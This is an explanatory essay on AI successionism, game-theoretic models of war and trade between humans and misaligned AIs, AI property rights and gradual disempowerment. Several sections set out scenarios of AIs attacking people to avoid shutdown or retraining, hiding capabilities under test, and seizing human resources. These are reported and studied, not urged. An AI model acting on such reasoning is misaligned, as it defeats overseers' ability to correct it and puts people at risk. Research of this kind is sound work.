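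Even if that is right, the duty applies only when it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Shiller thinks the last humans could be comfortable, with each other and their artificial children for company. But many people would consider having no biological children or grandchildren one of the greatest losses of their lives. Much of the disagreement between successionists and their critics is about how heavily to weigh this loss against the happiness of a vast number of AIs.

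A voluntary replacement would probably never be complete. If each generation were half the size of the one before, humanity would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to die out. Throughout that time, a few thousand people who kept having children could keep the species alive. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery.

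Replacing people by force would require a stronger argument than Shiller's. It would have to show that more value elsewhere could justify killing people who already exist. Some utilitarians accept that claim, but even Peter Singer argues in the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics* that a new happy being can make up for a painless killing only when the victim was not self-conscious. People are self-conscious, and they have plans that a happier successor would not fulfil for them.

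Kulveit also points out that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default would be good. He thinks a wiser humanity might choose to hand over the world after long reflection. But people today are in no position to make that decision for everyone who comes after them.

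### Favouring one's own kind

Another reply is that people need not accept replacement even if AI lives would be better. A parent who saves their own child from a fire does not have to show that the child is worth more than a neighbour's child, and people may likewise favour human beings without proving that humans are best. Vox similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

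Successionists answer that favouring humans because they are our own kind is like racism. According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Kulveit thinks this charge is effective because many people in Western countries grew up admiring civil-rights activists and do not want to be on the side of prejudice. Shiller finds our attachment to our own species understandable but sees no strong justification for it.

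The comparison with racism fails when a society decides not to build its successors. Racism wrongs people who already exist, but this decision wrongs no one, just as a couple who decide against a third child do not wrong that child. The comparison would be fair if people mistreated conscious AIs, because "they aren't human" would be a bad excuse. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. His argument would be strong if those AIs were conscious, but it would support giving them rights or not creating them, and neither requires people to give up their own lives.

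Another limit of partiality is that AIs could use the same reasoning to favour AIs. Someone who relies on it to defend humanity can't call a powerful AI irrational for preferring its own kind. Vox adds that "human" has never been a fixed category, since our species has always been changing itself. So it is unclear how different our descendants could become before we stopped owing them special loyalty.

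### Why the idea may spread

Kulveit thinks that successionism could become popular whether or not it is true, because it relieves a painful conflict. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Even people who don't expect a catastrophe may feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side of history, or find it hard to believe that technological progress could be bad. Successionism removes all these discomforts by presenting replacement as heroic or inevitable.

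According to Kulveit, such an ideology can draw on existing ideas and feelings, such as contempt for human cruelty, guilt about the environment, the idea that AIs are our children, and an admiration for strength that he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. Chatbots could help it spread, because some users grow attached to AI characters that claim to be conscious and ask for rights. Kulveit admits that successionism is only one way to escape the conflict, since developers can also tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for good people to build AI first.

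A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI risk. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about those people's ideas. The objection is a good one, because explaining why a belief is comforting doesn't show that it is false. Kulveit does give some counter-arguments, but in an appendix.

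His account can be tested. He expects the conflict to be strongest among people closest to AI development, so successionism should be more common among them than among similar people in other fields. Vox's anecdotes fit this prediction, but they are a poor test of it because they come from a symposium that selected its guests for their interest in the subject.

### Builders who don't mind extinction

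Hardly any well-known successionist endorses killing. The greater worry is that people who don't mind being replaced will build AI less carefully. Suppose a safety test would cut the chance of human extinction from 10 to 5 percent but delay a new model, and the developer counts the delay as a loss of 2 units. If the developer counts extinction as a loss of 100 units, the test saves 5 units on average and is worth running. If the developer thinks the survival of AI would make up for 80 percent of that loss, extinction counts as a loss of only 20 units. The test then saves 1 unit on average, which is less than the 2 lost to the delay, so the developer skips it.

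How careless a successionist would be depends on what they want from a successor. Someone who insists that it be conscious and morally better than humanity has good reason to test it thoroughly, since an AI without those qualities could ruin their hopes as well as everyone else's. The researcher at the symposium who was satisfied because AI had learned from human text had no such reason, since existing language models already meet that condition.

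Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), wants to develop AI as fast as possible to help the universe towards ever more intelligence. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Some influential people have associated themselves with e/acc. Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman's remark sounds like a joke, and people can support e/acc because they want faster technology or fewer rules, without wanting humanity to end.

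News coverage sometimes blurs the difference between hoping for human extinction, which reflects values opposed to human survival, and not minding it, which reflects indifference. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the AI industry. The headline describes people who want extinction, but the article describes them as "pretty okay with" it.

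Sutton provides the clearest link between successionism and a policy position. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and opposed "centralized control based on fear/safety". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he made a similar case at a conference in Edmonton held by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, where he is chief scientific adviser. He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. But many people who reject successionism also oppose strict regulation, and neither source shows that he changed any government's policy.

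Vox goes further and says that technology magnates sympathetic to the movement have cleared the way for their plans by winning over the Trump administration. That may be true of their plans to develop AI quickly, but those plans also serve their commercial interests, so their success is weak evidence that successionist ideas have shaped policy. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many AI developers hold such ideas, or documented a case in which a company skipped a precaution because its leaders didn't mind human extinction, though a company would be unlikely to give that as its reason.

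## When agents with different values fight and when they trade

Even an agent that doesn't care about people may prefer bargaining with them to fighting them, because war uses up resources. Political scientists and economists have long used simple models of when enemies fight and when they settle, and some writers now apply these models to AI. The models also help distinguish an agent that wants people gone from one that merely wants something else.

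### The bargaining model of war

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off.

Suppose that A and B dispute 100 units of land, energy or anything else they can divide. If they fight, A has a 0.8 probability of winning everything, and the war destroys 10 units of each side's resources. On average, A gets 80 − 10 = 70 units from fighting, and B gets 20 − 10 = 10. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 70, and B will let A have up to 90. The settlements in between, which both sides prefer to fighting, make up the bargaining range. Its width is 20 units, the total that the war would destroy.

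It doesn't matter why A and B want the units. Different values can even make a settlement easier. If half the units are farmland and half are computer chips, and A wants only the chips while B wants only the farmland, each can have everything it wants.

A peaceful settlement can still be harsh. B may end up with only 10 of the 100 units, and if A were certain to win at no cost, it would accept nothing less than all of them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful AI would have little reason to negotiate.

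### When one side wants the other gone

Suppose A also values B's elimination at D units, and winning the war would eliminate B. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × (100 + D) − 10, or 70 + 0.8D, to A. If B still concedes no more than 90, no settlement is acceptable to both sides once 0.8D exceeds the joint cost of 20, which happens when D exceeds 25.

B would probably concede more if defeat meant death. If B would give up all 100 units to survive, the range closes only when 70 + 0.8D exceeds 100, which happens when D is above 37.5.

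| D | Least that A accepts | Result if B concedes up to 90 | Result if B concedes everything to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | Peace possible | Peace possible |
| 20 | 86 | Peace possible | Peace possible |
| 30 | 94 | War | Peace possible |
| 40 | 102 | War | War |

In the last row, A would turn down the whole 100 units. B has nothing left to offer, because A wants B not to exist and B can't give up part of its existence and keep the rest. (A people might agree to have no more children, which could satisfy an enemy that was willing to wait.)

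Opposed values don't make war certain, however. With a D of 20, A would still rather settle. Deterrence can also widen the range. If B could raise A's cost of fighting from 10 to 30 units, A would settle for 20 units less. Even if B conceded no more than 90 units, it could then avoid war until D exceeded 50.

Spite has a different effect, because a spiteful agent gains when the other side loses. Suppose A counts every unit that B has as half a unit lost. War is then worth 70 − 5 = 65 to A, and a settlement that gives A x units is worth x − 0.5 × (100 − x). A now needs at least 76.7 units, so the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 20 units to about 13. If B is equally spiteful, it shrinks to about 7. If each side minds the other's gains as much as its own losses, the range shrinks to zero, because any damage war does to one side pleases the other by the same amount.

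Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, think it quite unlikely that an AI would be purely spiteful towards its opponent, or so unforgiving that it would rather punish an opponent forever than accept less than it demanded. They worry more about milder versions, which training might produce in the ways already described. Milder spite leaves some room for a settlement, but makes it more likely that other problems will prevent one.

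### Why rational agents fight anyway

According to Clifton and colleagues, rational agents that would both prefer peace can still go to war for three main reasons: private information, promises they can't make credible, and miscoordination. Any of these can lead to war between agents that aren't hostile to each other.

Agents can end up fighting when each has private information about its own strength or determination. Suppose A believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 50 percent. A demands at least 70 units and B offers at most 60, so they fight. With these costs, no deal is acceptable to both sides whenever A's estimate of its own chances is more than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of them.

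War can also start when one side is unsure of the other's strength and takes a gamble. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. A needs at least 70 units to settle if it is strong, but only 30 if it is weak. If B offers 70, it avoids war and keeps 30 for certain. If B offers 30, it keeps 70 when A is weak and gets an average of 10 from war when A is strong, for an overall average of 40. B therefore makes the low offer, and half the time this leads to a war that both sides would have avoided if B had known A's strength.

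A could say that it is strong, but it would say the same if it were weak. Proving its strength might expose a weakness or reveal a secret weapon. Goldstein expects these problems to be unusually severe between AIs and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can fully interpret AI systems, and a war would involve new kinds of weapons.

An AI may have good reason to hide its capabilities. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs lose little enough by hiding and are not too common, they all hide what they can do, including the ones that share human values. A rule meant to catch dangerous systems would then make capability tests uninformative, and finding that an AI had underperformed on purpose wouldn't show that it was misaligned.

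Even well-informed agents may fight if they can't trust each other's promises, especially when the balance of power is changing. Suppose B has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 units to it. By next year A will have an 80 percent chance of winning and will insist on at least 70 units. Waiting would leave B with 30 at most, so B attacks now. A would promise to let B keep 50 units permanently, since a war today is worth only 30 to A, but nothing would make A keep that promise once it was stronger.

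*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this problem creates a significant risk of war between states before one of them develops superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state about to gain a decisive advantage might convince its rival that it wouldn't abuse that advantage. Assurances alone wouldn't convince the rival, because a state that planned to abuse its advantage would give the same ones.

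The balance of power between people and AIs could change much faster than the balance between states usually does, since AI capabilities can jump and AIs may improve themselves. Goldstein proposes capping increases in capability for this reason. He also points out that human enemies have often limited their wars by sparing civilians or stopping at a border. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so limits that both sides could observe would be harder to find.

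Miscoordination happens when agents commit to incompatible demands. In the original example, A might publicly swear to accept no less than 85 units while B swears to concede no more than 75. No division satisfies both demands, so the agents go to war, although either demand alone would have left room for peace.

More intelligence might solve some of these problems. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* notes that advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that people can't. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could give opponents copies of themselves to inspect, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But AIs might become able to start a war before they could do any of this, or might fear falling behind while they tried. Stronger commitments can also make matters worse, since an agent that can bind itself to carrying out a threat may make more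 threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that bargaining often fails because of the agents' incentives, so making them more capable may not help.

Hostile values make all of these failures more likely. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists malevolent preferences as a separate cause of conflict alongside false beliefs and broken promises, but these causes also interact. When D was zero, war required a disagreement of more than 20 percentage points about A's chances. When D is 20, the range runs only from 86 to 90, so a disagreement of about 4 points is enough.

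### Could trade keep misaligned AI peaceful?

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how people and misaligned AIs would treat each other if the law gave AIs no rights. People would want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals they disliked. The AI would expect this and want to stop them. Each side can attack the other, trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI's first:

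| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. Attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. People also do better by attacking, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish a violent AI wouldn't change its choice, because it already expects people to shut it down.

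The prisoner's dilemma applies only if striking an unprepared opponent is better for the attacker than living in peace. If it weren't, each side would leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be harmed, for example by banning people from deleting them or changing their goals. People could still make AIs work for them. In the model, an AI that obeys under these rules gets a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this peace depends on people exploiting the AI, because if they let it do as it liked, it could gain by attacking them.

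Salib and Goldstein reject this remedy for two reasons. First, the AI has no reason to believe the promise. Anything people give up to protect the AI is a loss to them, and they could do better by pretending to respect its rights and then attacking, which pays 5,000. Second, the remedy works only if the payoffs happen to be right. The AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If attacking an unprepared opponent pays 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to share, but both sides still have reason to attack.

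One proposal is to give AIs some rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because if the AIs broke it, no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time.

Without a court, an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep the deal, each gets 3. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. When the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, so both keep the deal. Besides being able to enforce deals, an AI needs property rights, or someone could confiscate what it earned. It also needs the right to sue for damage, or people could threaten it into bad bargains.

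Each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by destroying the other. The rights succeed where the ban on harm failed because trade makes both sides richer, so neither has to give anything up.

If an AI heavily discounts later gains, valuing them less than immediate ones, no number of deals will make trading better than attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if the AI values each deal 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than it would gain by attacking. With these payoffs, the discount has to stay below 0.06 percent per deal. That is easy if they trade every day, because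 the limit is then about 20 percent a year, but very hard if they trade once a year.

Contracts also leave mutual attack possible, because a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights before AIs are dangerous, because choosing not to exploit AIs while people could still do so safely would be a convincing sign of good faith.

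Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis randomly chosen to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is good evidence that trade can change attitudes. But in neither case could one side replace everything the other produced, so we can't learn much from either about an AI that could.

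### How long would people have something to sell?

AIs might keep hiring people even after becoming better than people at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of income by doing it, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Likewise, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its chips to find primes.

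Trade with an AI can support people only if the AI is short of something they don't need to survive. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI that is short of chips gains by hiring them. Energy is different because people need it to live. Suppose a worker needs 10 units of energy a day to survive, and does a daily job that the AI could do itself with 4. An AI short of energy would offer at most 4 units for the work, and the worker would starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply.

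In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. The side that would lose a later war has a strong reason to strike early, and the other side knows this. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if it looks as if it could continue indefinitely.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which can threaten people but still have something to fear or gain from them. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are far more powerful than that.

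### Would a superintelligence plunder people or tax them?

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about very powerful AIs. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can buy it or steal it. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position and weakens that position step by step.

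At first, people can punish theft. The AI would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than steal and be punished. The threat of punishment is believable only if people lose less from punishing the AI than from the theft. If they lose 6 units from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If they lose 7 from punishing it, they will put up with the theft, and the AI steals.

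Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals and people can move to a rival's territory. If it takes everything, they leave, so it may prefer to take only part of what they have. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period if it takes less. Let δ be the value today of one unit in the next period. The AI holds back when

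δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is what the AI loses later by being greedy, and the right side is what it gains immediately. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5, meaning that it values a unit in the next period at least as much as half a unit today.

Thompson then assumes the AI has no rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. The formula stays the same, but for a different reason. If the AI takes everything, people have no incentive to produce much in future, so a patient AI taxes them instead. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who benefit when the subjects they can keep taxing prosper. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would have reason to keep them healthy and educated, and no reason to torture them if that made them less productive.

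In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by making just enough zinc for their own use, which leaves little worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and will otherwise ignore the people. Thompson bases this on a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

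Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected its makers to retrain it next month might grab what it could.

### An AI that wants people gone or can replace them

Thompson's argument depends on T, what the AI earns by taxing people, being larger than s, what it would earn after taking everything. This is reasonable while only people can produce what the AI wants. But s would rise if machines could do the same work on the same land, or if the AI got some satisfaction from people's absence, and both increases would have the same effect in the formula.

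| AI's gain in each later period without people (s) | Lowest δ at which it spares people |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 or more | None |

Suppose S is still 10 and T is still 6, but the AI can make 2 units per period by itself and values people's absence at another 4. Its s is then 6, and it will kill people rather than tax them at any δ below 1. If s is above 6, a more patient AI has more reason to kill people, because it cares more about the later periods in which it would be better off without them. Disaster then doesn't require a short-sighted AI, so Thompson's three conditions are not all necessary.

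The promise to pay in advance fails too, because it relies on an AI preferring to ignore people it can't get much from. An AI that wanted their land, or wanted them dead, wouldn't leave subsistence farmers alone. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But they could bribe it only if they still had something it wanted.

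Hostility undermines Salib and Goldstein's solution in a similar way. If an AI values each day without people as much as a day's trade with them, the benefits of trade never catch up with those of an attack. Salib told Filan that the model doesn't assume AIs want the exact opposite of what people want. He compared a conflict with an AI that valued human suffering to one between two countries that each insist on dominating the world, which they can't both do.

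Mohseni works out how much protection people have from an AI that is indifferent to them. Let h be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its potential output. A deal that the AI prefers to conflict can leave people as well off as before only if

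h < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose people need 10 percent of resources. If the AI could produce 80 percent of its output without people, their cooperation is worth up to 20 percent to it, so they may get what they need. If it could produce 95 percent without them, their cooperation is worth only 5 percent, which isn't enough. If people could also do damage worth 8 percent of the AI's output, their leverage would rise to 13 percent. But if that output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, the 8 percent would shrink to 0.8 percent.

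Competition between AIs does less to help people than Thompson suggests. Mohseni finds that it can raise people's share only to 1 − θ, because no AI will give more for people's cooperation than that cooperation is worth. Competition among people lowers their share, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, could do well while everyone else became poor.

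An AI that didn't need people might still leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs, people would lose nothing they had before when trade ended. This could protect them from an indifferent AI whose goals were modest or could be met elsewhere, but not from one that valued their absence.

Rival AIs might protect people from a hostile one, provided at least one rival wanted people alive and was strong enough to defend them. Deterrence is the other protection that doesn't depend on people being useful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. The threat would stop working once the AI could make its own chips beyond the system's reach, and it might never deter an agent willing to be destroyed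 along with everyone else.

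## Can law keep the peace among agents with different values?

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a very powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster by human standards, even if it had no wish to destroy humanity. The AI itself might be well satisfied with the outcome. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. If it valued people only as one kind of conscious being among many, their chances would be "at best unclear".

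The economist Robin Hanson thinks values matter less than this argument implies. People already live peacefully among millions of strangers who want different things, largely because of property, contracts and courts. If the same institutions worked with AIs, an indifferent AI might be no more dangerous than these strangers.

### Choosing a country to retire to

In a 2009 blog post, Hanson compared choosing future AIs to choosing a new country. Someone forced to emigrate would want friends nearby, cheap goods, demand for their skills and little crime. They would not look for a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or pick one by reading surveys of national values. Someone retiring abroad would worry less about demand for their skills, but just as much about prices and crime.

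Hanson thinks that while AIs are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once AIs are vastly more capable, he expects people to have few skills to sell and to live on what they own, so they will mostly need AIs to respect their property. He thinks AIs are most likely to do this if they use the same law among themselves as they use with people, because they could not then abandon that law without losing its protection themselves.

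Real retirees have two advantages that the comparison leaves out. They can choose a country with a long record of protecting pensioners, and they can leave if things get worse. Humanity has no centuries-long record of AI conduct to consult, and probably nowhere else to go.

### Three reasons to fear strangers

Hanson answered Chalmers directly in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), which lists three reasons why people might fear machines with different values:

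- **Fear of strangers.** Early humans could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger may have been the safest choice. Trade, law and treaties have since made this fear mostly obsolete. They require strangers to be predictable and to speak a language that people can translate, but not to share their values.
- **Being outbid by the rich.** Richer newcomers may buy the things that other people want, such as houses with a sea view. Different values help here, because newcomers who prefer mountains will leave the coast alone.
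- **War and theft.** Both still happen, but Hanson thinks that people prevent them mainly by making binding commitments and watching each other's actions, and very little by feeling empathy for distant foreigners.

If the rich were buying food and energy instead of sea views, the people they outbid could die. Hanson replies that returns on savings have long been high, so modest savings today could support many descendants as long as property rights remain secure.

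How well the law protects people depends on what they own. Suppose a family needs $10,000 a year for food, energy and housing, and its savings bring in $20,000. If competition from AIs triples the price of these necessities, the family is $10,000 short, although nobody has stolen anything. If it had put its savings into farmland and power stations, its income would probably have risen with the prices, but many people have no savings to invest.

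Hanson recommends making the division between people and AIs less important than other divisions. The two groups should live and work together, so that many alliances include both, and share institutions that treat them as equally as possible. Hanson later added that he was not calling AIs harmless or saying their values made no difference. He thought worrying about the overall difference in values distracted people from more useful precautions.

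### What shared values would add

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, replied to Hanson that two agents can share values in different senses. If two people both love chocolate, each wants chocolate for themselves, and the shared taste helps neither of them. But an AI could want a particular person to have chocolate. In principle, that would be worth far more to the person than trade. A customer gets a lot from the world economy, but would get much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please them.

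Despite this, Grace expected law to matter more than values in practice, because people can check conduct more easily than motives. They can't predict how a much more intelligent agent will pursue its goals, so they would struggle to tell from its actions what those goals are. Most people would also have no part in building the AI, and would have to trust whoever did. Grace compared this with how people control companies. An inspector can find out whether a factory gives its workers toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one for everybody.

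Grace's conclusion depends on no single AI taking control of everything almost at once. If one were going to, nobody could enforce laws against it, and its values would be the right thing to worry about. She thought it more likely that AIs would improve in steps, with none of them stronger than the rest of society for a long time.

### Exchange without shared aims

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, points out that an AI may try to do what someone wants either because it shares their goals or because it is working for pay. An AI that wants only paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips. The employer would get useful work without solving the much harder problem of giving the AI human values.

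Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with strange goals to campaign for legal rights and then earn money. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive people. This resembles Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

A group of AIs might still be strong enough to take over together. Barnett argues, in a comment on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that AIs are no more a natural alliance than clever people are. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one side. Anyone planning a violent takeover would have to tell possible allies, any of whom might expose the plan. An AI trained to catch other AIs lying would have no obvious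 reason to protect them just because they were also AIs.

Another commenter replied that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Otherwise, even AIs that never united could compete for land and energy until people had none left. Rival European empires fought each other for centuries and still took most of the land in the Americas between them.

Barnett's argument is therefore stronger against a coordinated revolt than against gradual dispossession. Copies of one model might also cooperate much more easily than clever people do, because they are likely to reason in the same way.

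### Would law protect people without power?

In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers raises two problems for Hanson's approach. Very powerful AIs may gain too little from people to make cooperation worthwhile, and they may have little reason to obey human law. Chalmers thinks anyone who relies on law must still care about the AIs' values, because whether they obey depends on what they want. In 2010 he had remarked that the AIs' own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

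Hanson compares the conflict between people and AIs with the conflict between old and young. Old people are weaker than young ones and often can't work, but in rich countries strangers usually honour their pensions. He proposes that courts strictly enforce retirement contracts and bequests that pay younger generations to keep up older loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear of weakening the other contracts their economy depended on. He accepts that this might not work in every scenario.

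In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson objects that Chalmers assumes a sudden gap in power, as if one machine emerged from a basement and took over the world. If progress is gradual, each generation of AIs will be only a little stronger than the one before. People have always been far weaker than their distant descendants, and this has not harmed them because neighbouring generations were roughly equal.

Unlike dead ancestors, a surviving human population would need food and land in every later generation. If each new generation of AIs has a 99 percent chance of honouring people's property, the chance that 100 generations in a row do so is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Hanson asks whether it would change much if a few people from each generation slept for a thousand generations and then woke up. This would probably change little for their descendants, but the sleepers would depend entirely on the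 goodwill and customs of the people who woke them.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith likewise thinks Hanson assumes too much when he expects laws against murder to keep working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

### Horses and gradual disempowerment

Hanson's example of being outbid is horses, most of which could no longer earn their keep after cars arrived.

Horses, however, owned nothing, while people now own nearly everything. Hanson hopes that people could live off their property after they stopped being useful as workers. But ownership protects someone only if others enforce it. A horse that legally owned a field would still have depended on people to keep builders out.

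*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why enforcement might weaken even if no AI ever rebelled. It extends an argument by Duvenaud, one of its authors, that governments serve people because they depend on them. Economies and cultures also depend on human labour, and people steer them by striking and by choosing what to buy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. If AIs did the work, workers would lose most of that income, leaving them with less money to spend as consumers and less power as citizens.

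The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may even get richer, but lose most of their influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or businesses might stop supplying human necessities because other customers paid more.

A government that no longer needed its citizens could legally weaken their property rights by changing the law. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to lobby for such changes, which would make them even richer.

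Kulveit and colleagues also describe how hostility to people could grow in this situation. An ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, which has limited the harm that anti-human ideas could do. If AIs could adopt and spread such an ideology, it could survive without human followers.

The argument is convincing about incentives, but it doesn't establish that people would let the process continue. When it began, they would still have votes, money and control of the police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress would continue without interruption while people lost power. Kulveit and colleagues reply to similar doubts by pointing out that pressures spread from one part of society to another. For instance, voters who tried to protect jobs would face companies that had grown rich by replacing workers.

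### "First they came for the humans"

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks that AIs would respect human property out of self-interest. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people alone.

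Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, Assadi's would still apply if human labour became worthless. Assadi's main evidence that seizing property is ruinous comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by about 40 percent, partly because of a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone, while AIs might take it from one group that produced nothing.

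Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objects that AIs could agree to seize the property of anyone who did no useful work, since working AIs would not be at risk of losing their own. Assadi answers that today's working AIs will one day be obsolete too, and will then want the law to protect their savings. That seems right if newer AIs keep replacing older ones, but much less so if owners can upgrade the older ones indefinitely. Assadi suggests that people might be upgraded too, but Filan expects this to be harder because engineers can design AIs to be easy to modify.

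Filan also worries that one breach could lead to others. If each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and 200 of them decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. The other AIs would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police each other to protect the system.

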